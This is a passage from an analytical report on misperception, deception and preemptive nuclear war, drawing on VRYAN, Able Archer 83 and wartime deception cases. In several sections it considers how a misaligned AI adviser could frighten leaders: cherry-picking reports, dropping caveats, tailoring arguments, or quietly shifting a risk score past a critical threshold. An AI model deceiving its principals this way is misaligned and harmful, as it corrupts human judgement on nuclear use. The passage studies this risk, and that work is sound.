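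An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a leader puts the chance that the adversary is planning to attack at 20%. A state planning an attack would put its forces on alert 90% of the time, and a state that was only frightened would do so 60% of the time. An alert then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not. To update, multiply the odds by this ratio:

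- odds before the alert = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25
- odds after the alert = 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or a probability of 27%

If there is no alert, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and the probability drops to 6%.

Now suppose the leader doesn't see how threatening his own forces look, and thinks that a peaceful adversary would go on alert only 10% of the time. The ratio for an alert becomes 9. The last column below assumes that the adversary is in fact peaceful and goes on alert 60% of the time.

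| How often the leader thinks a peaceful adversary would go on alert | Belief after an alert | Belief after no alert | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 27% | 6% | 19% |
| 10% (too low) | 69% | 3% | 43% |

With the correct figure, the leader's fear falls slightly on average, from 20% to 19%. He is sometimes too afraid, but the evidence tends to reduce his fear. With the wrong figure, his average fear more than doubles, although the adversary is peaceful and every report of an alert is true. The leader is mistaken about what a peaceful adversary would do, and an inspector checking the reports wouldn't find that mistake.

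Rational states can still remain suspicious of each other. If both sides are so suspicious that a peaceful state would go on alert as often as an aggressive one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither side learns anything from an alert. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) surveys models of this kind. In the simplest one, both sides always choose conflict when mistrust is high enough, even if both would prefer peace. On Kydd's account, a state can escape this mistrust by giving up something that an aggressor would not be willing to give up.

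### What leaders and intelligence services look at

The concession works only if the other side notices it and takes it seriously. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo, examines how Britain judged Nazi Germany's long-term intentions, and how the United States, under Carter and in Reagan's second term, judged the Soviet Union's. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Yarhi-Milo developed the paper into the book *Knowing the Adversary*.

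Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting the other leader, while intelligence services relied on weapons, which they were best at counting. Both approaches went badly wrong, for different reasons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, while Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues drew conclusions from Hitler's private assurances.

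Leaders also disagreed about the same events. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter's view of it changed drastically, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Mikhail Gorbachev's substantial concessions reassured Reagan, partly because the two had met, but did not reassure his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger.

American leaders did not use the formal intelligence estimates to judge Soviet intentions in either Cold War case. That makes advisory capture look harder, since an AI that wrote all of them might have had little effect on the president's view of Moscow. An adviser that a leader consults every day might influence that leader more than a printed estimate, but none of the three cases tests that. All three also involve democracies judging long-term intentions, not an attack expected within days.

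An adviser would find it hard to distort counts of missiles and submarines, because several agencies can check the same satellite images, but easier to distort what leaders and analysts take those counts to mean. Yarhi-Milo found that American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those projections. With that method, a biased assumption about intentions would produce a projection that seemed to support it.

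A leader's impressions from a face-to-face meeting are largely out of an adviser's reach. But many leaders rarely meet their adversaries, and a leader without personal impressions may give more weight to some other vivid item, such as an intercepted remark. Reviewers should therefore look at which items reach the leader as well as whether the overall estimate is sound. (Deceivers in wartime have often worked by feeding the enemy's existing beliefs.)

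An adviser can also affect which options a leader considers. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared building while Russia did nothing, doing nothing while Russia built, and both building, and concluded that Britain should build. It didn't mention the option of neither building.

The effect on the government's own conduct would be the hardest to undo. If the government raises its alert level and the adversary does the same in response, the leader receives true reports of enemy preparations from sources the adviser never tampered with.

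### Why most spirals stop before war

This spiral rarely ends in war. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades, went through the war scare of 1983, and never fought each other directly. Jervis asked why, if the security dilemma is so powerful, "are we not all dead?" Part of his answer was that states are hard to destroy, and a state that can survive a surprise attack needn't act on the first ambiguous sign of one. Forces that can survive a first strike therefore slow the spiral as well as raising the critical probability.

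Most spirals probably end without war, though nobody has a good count because historians study wars more than near misses. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) lists other ways misperception can cause war, including overconfidence and failure to prepare, so even a war that followed a spiral may have had another cause.

If each side answers the other's latest military step with one that is a fixed multiple of its size, the spiral dies out when the two sides' multiples have a product below 1. Suppose both multiples are 0.8, so their product is 0.64. A first step of 10 leads to 8 from the other side, then 6.4, then 5.1, and the first side's steps add up to about 28 before the process dies out.

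If a slanted adviser raised one side's response rate from 0.8 to 1.3, the product of the two rates would be 1.04, and the steps would keep growing even if the other government had perfectly accurate information. Lewis Fry Richardson, who built the first mathematical models of arms races, said that such equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. Poast (2021), in *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"*, traces this remark through Jervis's book. Leaders often do stop to think, which is a good reason to expect fewer runaway spirals than the equations predict.

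The effect of a misunderstanding also depends on whether both sides can see it. In the repeated models that Acemoglu and Wolitzky survey, public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict. Two governments can discuss a false alarm they both know about. An adviser's slant would be private, at least at first, so the other government would see only a hostile response it couldn't explain.

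Officials might still prefer an adviser that erred toward alarm. Some excess suspicion could be sensible when building weapons in peacetime, because a government can reverse most of its mistakes and, as Jervis pointed out, a needless arms race may do less harm than mistaking an aggressor for a friend. That reasoning doesn't apply to nuclear first use, because wrongly attacking would be nearly as bad as being attacked.

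The undeceived government also has some control. In the example, if it noticed that its adversary was overreacting and cut its own response rate from 0.8 to 0.7, the product of the two rates would fall to 0.91 and the spiral would level off.

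## The Soviet VRYAN program and the Able Archer exercise of 1983

VRYAN, a Soviet intelligence program of the 1970s and 1980s, is the closest precedent for a machine that estimates the risk of a surprise attack. The name is an acronym of the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and some historians drop the first letter and write RYaN. The program used a computer model to score Soviet power against American power. Soviet and allied spies also collected signs for the program that the United States and NATO were preparing to strike. Historians still disagree about how much the model or the spying campaign frightened Soviet leaders.

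Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government released the report in 2015 but blacked out many passages, often including the ones that would identify a source. The pages on the model repeatedly qualify claims with "reportedly."

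### A score for Soviet power

The KGB developed the VRYAN computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the two superpowers without a computer. The model's database held about 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves, and the Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

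The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and gave the Soviet Union a score on the same scale:

| Soviet score | How the KGB's experts read it |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score reported by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, dangerously inferior |

The score measured relative strength. The KGB's analysts treated it as a warning of attack only because they assumed that the United States might strike first if it ever gained decisive superiority. The score could have been much the same whether the American president wanted peace or war, so a score of 45 was weak evidence about American intentions. An official who doubted the danger would have had to challenge the analysts' assumption, since checking the data would not have helped.

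The score was more informative about whether the Soviet Union could survive an attack, which a leader must also doubt before preemption makes sense. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the model's pessimism on this point was probably justified. No Soviet bombers stood ready for immediate take-off, and only 15 to 18% of the missile submarines were normally at sea. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. But that is still about 1,500 warheads, enough to destroy the United States as a functioning country. A model that compares surviving warheads with a long list of military targets will make a country look far more exposed than one that estimates whether those warheads would deter an attack.

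Soviet planners also overestimated the range of the Pershing II, a fast and accurate American missile that NATO was due to deploy in West Germany in late 1983. They calculated that it would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 km, but its actual range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

The part of the report about scores below 40 is the most alarming and the least clear. At that level, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The report then includes a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks, but censors blacked out the words that introduce it, so it could be a plan, one officer's opinion or a rumour. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans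 based on the model, and no apparent link between the model and military plans. It called the model's influence on the Politburo unclear. It suspected that the leaders found a number persuasive because nearly all of them had trained as engineers, but this was a guess.

### Asking spies for signs of attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first. He made military warning the KGB's top priority and pressed allied services, especially Czechoslovakia's, to join in. Andropov became the Soviet leader in November 1982. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations in NATO capitals a standing order to watch for preparations for a nuclear attack and to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

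The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), describes a long list of indicators that the KGB and its partners worked on. Combined with those in the American report, they include:

- unusually full car parks at the White House and odd arrival times for secretaries
- officials abruptly leaving dinners, balls and receptions
- extra maintenance on nuclear missiles, and protective suits for troops
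- blood drives, vaccination drives and checks on fallout shelters
- museums closing to move their collections
- assets moving to banks in neutral countries, and sales of gold, jewellery and rare paintings
- the mass slaughter of livestock

Many of these indicators would appear before a war, but most also appear in peacetime, and blood drives are routine. An indicator is useful only if analysts know how often it appears when no attack is coming.

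The best-documented station is London. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for British intelligence, later described its response. None of the London officers who reported on politics for VRYAN believed that an attack was close, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but they kept sending material. In March 1984 the station sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about an exercise at Greenham Common, a British base for American cruise missiles. The station had taken the story from a newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. Headquarters singled out for praise a report about a local campaign for blood donors.

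KGB stations usually left specific sources out of their reports, so Moscow could not easily tell when supposedly secret intelligence had come from a newspaper. The board described a self-reinforcing cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports, which made them more anxious.

This can mislead even a careful analyst, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Moscow starts with a 5% probability of attack and gives each alarming report a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Ten such reports, counted as independent, multiply the odds by 1.2^10, or about 6.2, which raises the estimate to about 25%. But if the stations would have sent ten alarming reports whether or not an attack was coming, because headquarters insisted on them, the batch has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate should still be 5%.

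The demand for a report every two weeks could have eased fears of an attack, because regular reports of nothing unusual would have been evidence against one. The KGB had never required such reports before, and the London station often failed to send them, so headquarters lost some of the evidence that might have reassured it.

### November 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The first Pershing II missiles were due within months. Andropov was seriously ill, and he was probably the only man who could authorise nuclear use at a moment's notice.

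From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the exercise's scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe led NATO to use nuclear weapons on a limited scale and then in an all-out attack. The 1983 version had some new features. Staff tested new release procedures and sent messages that moved the forces, on paper, from normal readiness to a general alert. Some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

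Soviet military doctrine expected an attack to begin in just this way, with NATO turning a large exercise into a real offensive. The board reported several unusual measures on the Soviet side:

- Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them.
- Commanders stopped all flights except intelligence flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
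- Some units went to 30-minute readiness around the clock, with assigned targets.
- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, well above the number in earlier years.

US intelligence found no sign of the large-scale mobilisation it expected before a Soviet attack, and did not learn the extent of the air alert until two weeks after the exercise.

Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for US air forces in Europe, noticed the heightened alert as it happened but recommended against raising American readiness in response. If he had advised raising it, Soviet commanders would have received true reports of American forces preparing for action, during an exercise that some of them may already have distrusted. The spiral model describes this mechanism, which doesn't require a deceiver. The board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", since nobody had told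 Perroots that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, spent 12 years getting the board's report released. The group's presentation of it, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper 2015), suggested that Perroots's decision may have ended the war scare. The board's chronology doesn't fit that very well. In the spring of 1984 the Soviet Navy sent out about 23 ballistic missile submarines in the largest dispersal that US intelligence had ever detected, and the Politburo kept army trucks out of the harvest for the first time since 1968. Perroots may well have prevented an escalation in November 1983, but the wider Soviet fear subsided only in late 1984.

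### How American analysts dismissed the fear

In special estimates of May and August 1984, US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The agencies thought Soviet talk of war was propaganda meant to stop the missile deployments and damage Reagan politically. Their main evidence was that the Soviet Union had not put its forces as a whole on alert.

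The conclusion may have been right, but the estimates were far too confident. The analysts who wrote them admitted that they had inadequate information on Soviet leaders' thinking and had not been able to examine in detail how the Soviets had assessed recent NATO exercises. Some analysts also assumed that any Soviet unit they knew nothing about had stayed at normal readiness. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told the board that he found it hard to believe the Soviets could fear an American strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was, but the Soviets did not know American intentions as he did.

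In June 1984 CIA director William Casey disagreed with the agencies' assessment in a memo to Reagan. He argued that propaganda is cheap, while many of the Soviet measures were expensive. Factories had switched from making tractors to making tanks, and the army had delayed troop rotations and called up more reservists. A government that was only pretending to be afraid would be less likely to pay for such measures, so they are better evidence of fear than speeches are. Reagan called the events "really scary". The agencies changed their assessment in 1988, but only in a tightly restricted annex that few policymakers saw. The board proposed that analysts set out several explanations and the consequences of wrongly rejecting each.

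### The historians' dispute

Miles thinks the claim that the exercise nearly led to war is wrong. His article draws on archives in former Warsaw Pact countries, mainly East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and makes separate arguments about the computer, the main witness and events during the week of the exercise.

He argues that the RYaN computer system was still a research project in November 1983, which the KGB ran from a research institute. About a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the KGB had not yet made the main decisions about it. The Warsaw Pact's services were still arguing over which indicators to use, and settled the final list of 292 only in 1986. Many officials also distrusted RYaN. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called it a burdensome waste of time, and even Gordievsky later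 said that Soviet intelligence professionals hadn't taken the warning system seriously.

Miles traces most of the evidence for a near-war to four books that retell Gordievsky's recollections. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, and he took the telegram as a sign that Moscow feared the countdown to war had begun. No such telegram has been found in the archives, and KGB officers who served in Washington at the time don't recall one.

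For the week itself, Miles has some quite strong evidence that the people watching NATO understood what they were seeing:

- East German planners knew the script in advance, and wrote that the nuclear phase reflected the aims of the exercise and not NATO's view of the world.
- A spy for East Germany at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war.
- Soviet officers listened to the test signals on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order.
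- The Politburo held an emergency meeting over the Korean airliner, but when it met on 15 November, just after Able Archer, it discussed only domestic business.

Miles also points to 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning satellite reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Miles argues that commanders expecting an attack would have been slower to dismiss the warning.

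The date the alert ended bears on whether the Soviets genuinely feared an attack. Miles puts it at 9 November, the day the exercise script reached nuclear use. A government that feared an attack under cover of the exercise would hardly have relaxed that day. The board wrote only that the Soviets had evidently withdrawn the alert by 11 November, when the exercise ended. Withdrawal on that date would fit a genuine fear much better.

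Jones and colleagues made the opposite case five years before Miles's article, so they don't address his evidence from the East. They stressed that the board had access to all the US intelligence files on NATO's actions and the Soviet response. They also listed features of the 1983 exercises that could have looked like real preparations for war. In the weeks before Able Archer, 170 flights brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. During the exercise, commands moved to their alternate war headquarters, and some participants mistakenly referred to B-52 bomber sorties as "strikes". These details explain why an observer might have been alarmed, but they don't show that anyone in Moscow was. Miles treats the troop movements as something both alliances did and expected every autumn.

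In 2021 the State Department published more documents on the episode, including a 1989 letter by Perroots. According to these documents, the alert in the Soviet air forces involved preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. That makes it harder to describe the response as routine counter-signalling. But air force commanders can order such preparations as a precaution, and the documents don't establish what the Politburo believed.

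Both accounts have weaknesses. The KGB's archives are closed, so the East European files may not reflect what the Politburo heard each month. Retired Soviet officials had reasons to deny having panicked. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general, told an interviewer in 1991 that the General Staff had not thought war imminent, but the board's report quotes him as calling war "imminent" in 1984. The board's account relied mostly on Western intelligence and defectors. The board wrote that the depth of Soviet concern about Able Archer was "difficult to gauge", which is more cautious than the headlines its report inspired.

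There is strong evidence that parts of the Soviet air force went on alert and that Soviet leaders worried for years about losing the strategic balance, but only weak evidence that they expected an attack that week. The two accounts of the computer may conflict less than they seem to, because the model the board described was an index of national power, while Miles's documents mostly concern a system for spotting preparations for attack. The KGB could have had a working index and an unfinished warning system at the same time, though nobody has shown that it did.

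### VRYAN compared with an AI adviser

If the board is right, a machine and the bureaucracy around it unintentionally helped to keep the leaders of a nuclear state afraid for about three years. The machine didn't create the fear, though, as American analysts concluded in 1988 that the VRYAN collection effort grew out of the leadership's own concern. The Soviet Union also did not use nuclear weapons first, even though its forces were vulnerable and its doctrine favoured preemption, both of which should have lowered the critical probability. On this reading, VRYAN is decent evidence that a machine can amplify a leader's fear, and some evidence that amplified fear is still far from enough to make a leader order a strike.

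If Miles is right, the chain broke earlier, because officials didn't trust the machine and largely ignored it. They had good reason to doubt a Soviet computer in 1983, so their scepticism is weak evidence of how staff would treat a chatbot that they use every day and mostly find works.

In both accounts, officers who didn't believe in the danger reported signs of it anyway, and Miles himself quotes Gordievsky on this. This distortion doesn't depend on anyone trusting a computer, and an honest AI that summarised such reports for a leader would pass it on unless it knew why the officers had sent them. The evidence comes largely from Gordievsky at the London station, but the behaviour is so ordinary that officers at other stations probably did the same.

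VRYAN's errors came from a crude assumption and poor data rather than any aim of its own, and officials could see both flaws. An AI trying to frighten a leader would have little reason to rely on evidence such as blood drives, which sceptics could easily ridicule. It could pick the reports that were hardest to dismiss, leave out the reassuring ones, and use different arguments with different readers. It might also work at several points between the intelligence collectors and the leader, whereas the Politburo received VRYAN's findings in a monthly report that everyone knew came from the KGB.

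The score would have been easy to manipulate. If it was a simple weighted sum, marking down every Soviet entry by one ninth would have lowered it from 45 to 40, the critical level. There were 40,000 entries, most of them matters of judgement, so no single change would have looked suspicious. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the reported score stayed above 40.

VRYAN also had advantages that a misaligned AI might lack, since Andropov and Kryuchkov wanted the program and rewarded people for supplying it with information. An AI adviser would have to find leaders who were already afraid or make others afraid.

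VRYAN's influence faded slowly. By the board's account, the attack that Moscow had expected for more than two years never came. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister and one of the firmest believers in an American attack, died in December 1984, and another prominent pessimist, the chief of the General Staff, had already lost his post. When the acting head of the London station raised VRYAN with a senior KGB friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend replied only with a swear word. This correction took years, and a leader who feared an attack within days would not have had that long.

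## Wartime deceptions that worked by confirming what the enemy believed

VRYAN did not involve a deceiver, but governments at war have used planners, spies and fake armies to mislead their enemies, and historians know a good deal about how the best of these efforts turned out. Three famous deceptions, by Germany in 1941, the Allies in 1944 and Egypt in 1973, maintained an enemy's mistaken belief even as evidence against it accumulated. Deceptions that frightened a state at peace into attacking are much harder to find.

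### Stalin in 1941

In the spring of 1941 Germany moved about three million soldiers towards the Soviet border, far too many to hide. Stalin believed that Hitler would not start a war in the east before beating Britain, that he would make demands before attacking, and that the British were trying to trick the Soviet Union into fighting Germany. German deception gave Stalin explanations that fitted these beliefs. The Germans spread a story that the troops in the east were a cover for an invasion of England. Rumours of a coming ultimatum suggested that Stalin would have time to bargain.

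Dozens of warnings of a German attack reached Moscow from Soviet spies in Berlin and Tokyo, from Churchill and from German deserters. In mid-June a source in the German air ministry reported that preparations were complete, and Stalin scrawled an obscene dismissal on the report. Germany attacked on 22 June and destroyed more than a thousand Soviet aircraft on the first day.

Stalin badly wanted to avoid war in 1941, so he might have dismissed the warnings of a German invasion even without the German deception. But the deception clearly made a preemptive Soviet strike less likely. In May, Soviet planners had drafted a proposal to attack the German army while it was still assembling. The surviving copy is unsigned and historians disagree about whether Stalin saw it, but he never ordered the attack.

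### Operation Fortitude

In 1944 most German commanders expected the Allies to invade France at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, though Hitler sometimes thought Normandy more likely. Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception plan, reinforced the commanders' expectation by simulating an army group in south-east England under General George Patton, using radio traffic, dummy landing craft and false reports from double agents. After the Normandy landings on 6 June, German commanders still feared a second, larger landing and kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

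Some of those troops would probably have stayed there anyway, since a second landing was a reasonable fear. The Allies also had advantages that few deceivers get. British intelligence controlled essentially all of Germany's agents in Britain, and the Allies could read enough German coded traffic to see which stories the Germans believed. An AI that drafts a leader's briefings and sees the follow-up questions would have similar insight into what the leader believes.

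German trust in British-run double agents was hard to shake. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) describes how British intelligence tried to discredit one of its own double agents to make the others look more reliable. The Germans went on believing in him however blatantly he misbehaved.

### Israel in 1973

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft or missiles to counter Israel's air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This assumption, which became known as "the Concept", had rested on good evidence, including material from a highly placed Egyptian source. But in late 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a limited war without waiting for those weapons.

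Egypt repeatedly moved troops up to the Suez Canal for exercises and then sent them back. In the spring of 1973 Israel's chief of staff ordered a costly alert, although military intelligence thought war unlikely. No attack came, and the intelligence chiefs gained credibility. That autumn Egypt presented its build-up as another exercise and spread word that reservists were going home. On 5 October Israeli military intelligence still called war improbable. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon.

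The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, blamed the intelligence chiefs' stubborn attachment to the Concept and recommended removing the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira.

By the morning of 6 October, a last-minute warning had made Israel's leaders nearly certain that war would start that day. The chief of staff asked to bomb first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, mainly because Israel would need American help and might lose it by looking like the aggressor. Most outside experts think Israel already had nuclear weapons. This is only one case, and Meir expected Israel to survive the first blow, but her decision fits the wider record of leaders reluctant to preempt.

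### Attempts to count

According to Heuer, the American deception scholar Barton Whaley collected 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception from 1914 to 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, and in 79% of the cases the deceiver exploited what the target already believed. No deceiver kept perfect secrecy, and the victims always had some warning.

Whaley also studied 168 battles in 17 wars over the same period. Davis and Grabo, two US officials whose job was to warn of attacks, summarize this work in their 1972 seminar paper *Deception*. Attackers lost only one of the 50 battles in which they achieved intense surprise, but 30 of the 50 in which they had no initial surprise. Of 61 strategic surprises, Whaley could credit only four to the attacker's secrecy, while deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82%.

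These figures probably overstate how well deception works. A deception that the target ignored may leave little trace, and historians have less reason to write about it. If they recorded every success but only one failure in five, Whaley's 91 successes in every 100 cases would correspond to about 45 failures, not nine, and the true success rate would be about 67%.

The 79% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that deceivers usually build on existing beliefs but not that they have to. If both of Whaley's percentages describe the same 100 deceptions, nine failed and 21 did not exploit the target's beliefs. Even if all nine failures were among those 21, the other 12 succeeded, a rate of 57%.

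In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington took a random sample of 40 battles, which avoided a bias toward famous cases. He found deception in 30–53% of military operations and contrasted this with earlier estimates of more than 80%. Whaley's 82% isn't directly comparable because it was a share of strategic surprises. Skeffington's sample is small, but it is the better guide to how common deception is. His figure doesn't measure how often deception succeeded.

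A CIA-sponsored study, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, distilled historical cases and psychological research into ten rules. The best known is that it is easier to maintain an opponent's existing belief than to change it. The study drew on Whaley's work, so its agreement with him is weaker evidence than an independent count would be.

A more basic limit of all these counts, for the question of nuclear first use, is that they can't show how often anyone has tried to provoke an attack by deception, or how often it worked. Whaley's five types of deception concern whether an attack is coming, when, where, in what strength and in what style, all of which an attacker hides from a victim. A government tricked into starting a war would appear in such data, if at all, as the side that achieved surprise.

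### Why these deceptions last

Heuer thought that deceptions seldom fail when they fit what the target already believes. Much of his explanation is that intelligence arrives a little at a time. Analysts who worked on the Middle East before the 1973 war told an American review that they had compared each day's reports with the previous day's and rarely looked at all the reports together. Ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of an attack, should together raise the estimated probability of an attack from 5% to 75%, but analysts who set each one aside as too weak to change their minds will stay at 5%.

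Once analysts have put a view in writing, they and their organisation have a stake in defending it. They also tend to sort sources into reliable and unreliable, then treat the reliable ones as certain. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports all being right, and each has an 80% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 51% chance.

Impressions can also outlast the evidence for them. In one experiment that Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received feedback on their performance. The experimenters then revealed that the feedback was unrelated to how well they had done, but participants still believed they were good or bad at the task. If this holds in government, withdrawing a false report might not undo its effect on a leader.

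A long record of honest reports can make a false one believable. Before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet Union announced military exercises as cover for its troop movements. According to Davis and Grabo, many American analysts accepted the announcements because earlier ones had always been accurate, and some reviews written after the invasion still described the exercises as real. People would have the same reason to believe an AI adviser that had been right about shipping and troop movements for years.

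The same habits make a target harder to deceive when the deception contradicts what the target believes. To reach a critical probability of 60%, a leader who starts at 5% needs evidence that multiplies the odds of attack by about 28, while one who already fears attack and starts at 40% needs evidence that multiplies them by only 2.25. Most of what helped the deceivers of 1941 and 1973 would work against an AI trying to frighten a calm leader, but with a leader like Andropov the AI would be confirming an existing belief.

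Some officials may lean towards alarm even when their leader does not. Heuer expected watch office staff, who look for signs of attack all day, to overestimate the chance of one, and he thought this would make it very hard to convince them that nothing was happening. This bias should also make them easier to alarm, and they are among the people most likely to handle an AI's warnings first.

Telling analysts to watch for deception may not help much. Whaley found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed attack plans. The recipients believed all five forged sets and rejected four of the five genuine ones. Ten cases is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because a forger writes what the enemy expects, while a real plan for a surprise attack usually contains something unexpected.

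### Deceptions that made a target afraid

Most deceptions that exaggerated an enemy's strength made the target more cautious. At Yorktown in 1862, the Confederate general John Magruder marched his troops around in view of a much larger Union army to make them look more numerous. The Union commander, George McClellan, began a month-long siege when he could probably have broken through. The CIA-sponsored study named its best-known rule after Magruder. In Guatemala in 1954, the CIA used radio broadcasts to make a few hundred rebels sound like a large army. Many officers would not fight for President Jacobo Árbenz, partly because they feared an American invasion, and he resigned.

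The model of first strikes predicts this caution, because an enemy that looks stronger raises the critical probability.

Exaggerating an enemy's hostility has sometimes pushed governments towards war. In January 1939 British ministers received reports that Germany was about to invade the Netherlands. The reports were false, and opponents of Hitler inside German intelligence may well have planted them. Within weeks the cabinet decided to treat such an invasion as a cause for war and to hold military talks with France. In March, days after German troops entered Prague, Romania's envoy in London, Virgil Tilea, claimed that Germany had given his country something close to an ultimatum. His own government denied it, but the scare contributed to Britain's guarantee to Poland two weeks later. Both false alarms also alerted the cabinet to a real danger, and Britain didn't attack anyone because of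 them.

In 1870 Bismarck, then Prussia's chief minister, shortened an account of a conversation between his king and the French ambassador so that it read like an exchange of insults, and released it to the press. He changed the account only by cutting it, as an AI does when it summarises. France declared war six days later, but its leaders acted from anger and overconfidence, not from fear of an imminent attack.

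The closest case to a false warning that led to a preemptive war is from May 1967, when Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. President Gamal Abdel Nasser moved his army into the Sinai desert. His chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, went to Syria and found no sign of the Israeli build-up, but Nasser kept his troops there. He demanded the withdrawal of UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. On 5 June Israel launched the preemptive war that Betts thinks was clearly right.

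Historians disagree about whether the Soviet officials lied or were mistaken. Either way, Egypt responded to the false report with steps that led Israel to strike first. The report was exposed as false within days, but Egypt did not reverse those steps, perhaps because Nasser had found other reasons for them, such as his standing among Arab governments.

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a stronger candidate for a state at peace attacking on fabricated evidence, because a defector had invented some of the claims about Iraqi weapons. But the officials who used his claims were already arguing for war and feared a future danger more than an imminent attack.

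In none of these cases did a deceiver convince a reluctant leader that an attack was imminent and so lead them to strike first. That is some evidence that doing so is difficult, but it is weakened by the fact that successes would be hard to spot. The deceiver would have every reason to stay silent, and the government that struck would have to admit it had been fooled. Preemptive wars are also so rare that even a method that often worked might have produced no example.

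Being deceived once can make a government see threats that aren't there. When Sadat announced in November 1977 that he was willing to go to Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence judged that the visit was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack. The Israeli government received him anyway, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979.

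## How governments have exaggerated threats to themselves

A government can overestimate a threat even if no enemy plants false reports. American officials did so at least four times between 1957 and 2003, badly enough to change policy, though much of their raw intelligence was genuine. The errors mostly arose when people selected, summarized and interpreted that intelligence, which is work an AI adviser would also do.

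An estimate can bend inside a government in several ways:

- Pressure from above: a leader lets analysts know which answer is welcome, or punishes the unwelcome one.
- Selective use: somebody passes on the reports that support a conclusion and holds back the rest.
- Dropped caveats: "probably" and "we have little information" disappear as a text gets shorter.
- Anticipation: analysts work out what their readers expect and write it without anyone asking, much as AI systems that agree with their users do.

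### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap", a coming Soviet lead in ICBMs. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the main official forecasts, and Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* adds those of the separate armed services. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the Soviet Union actually had four ICBMs.

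| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs around mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | Up to 500 possible |
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 |
| 1960 | Air Force | About 200 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 |

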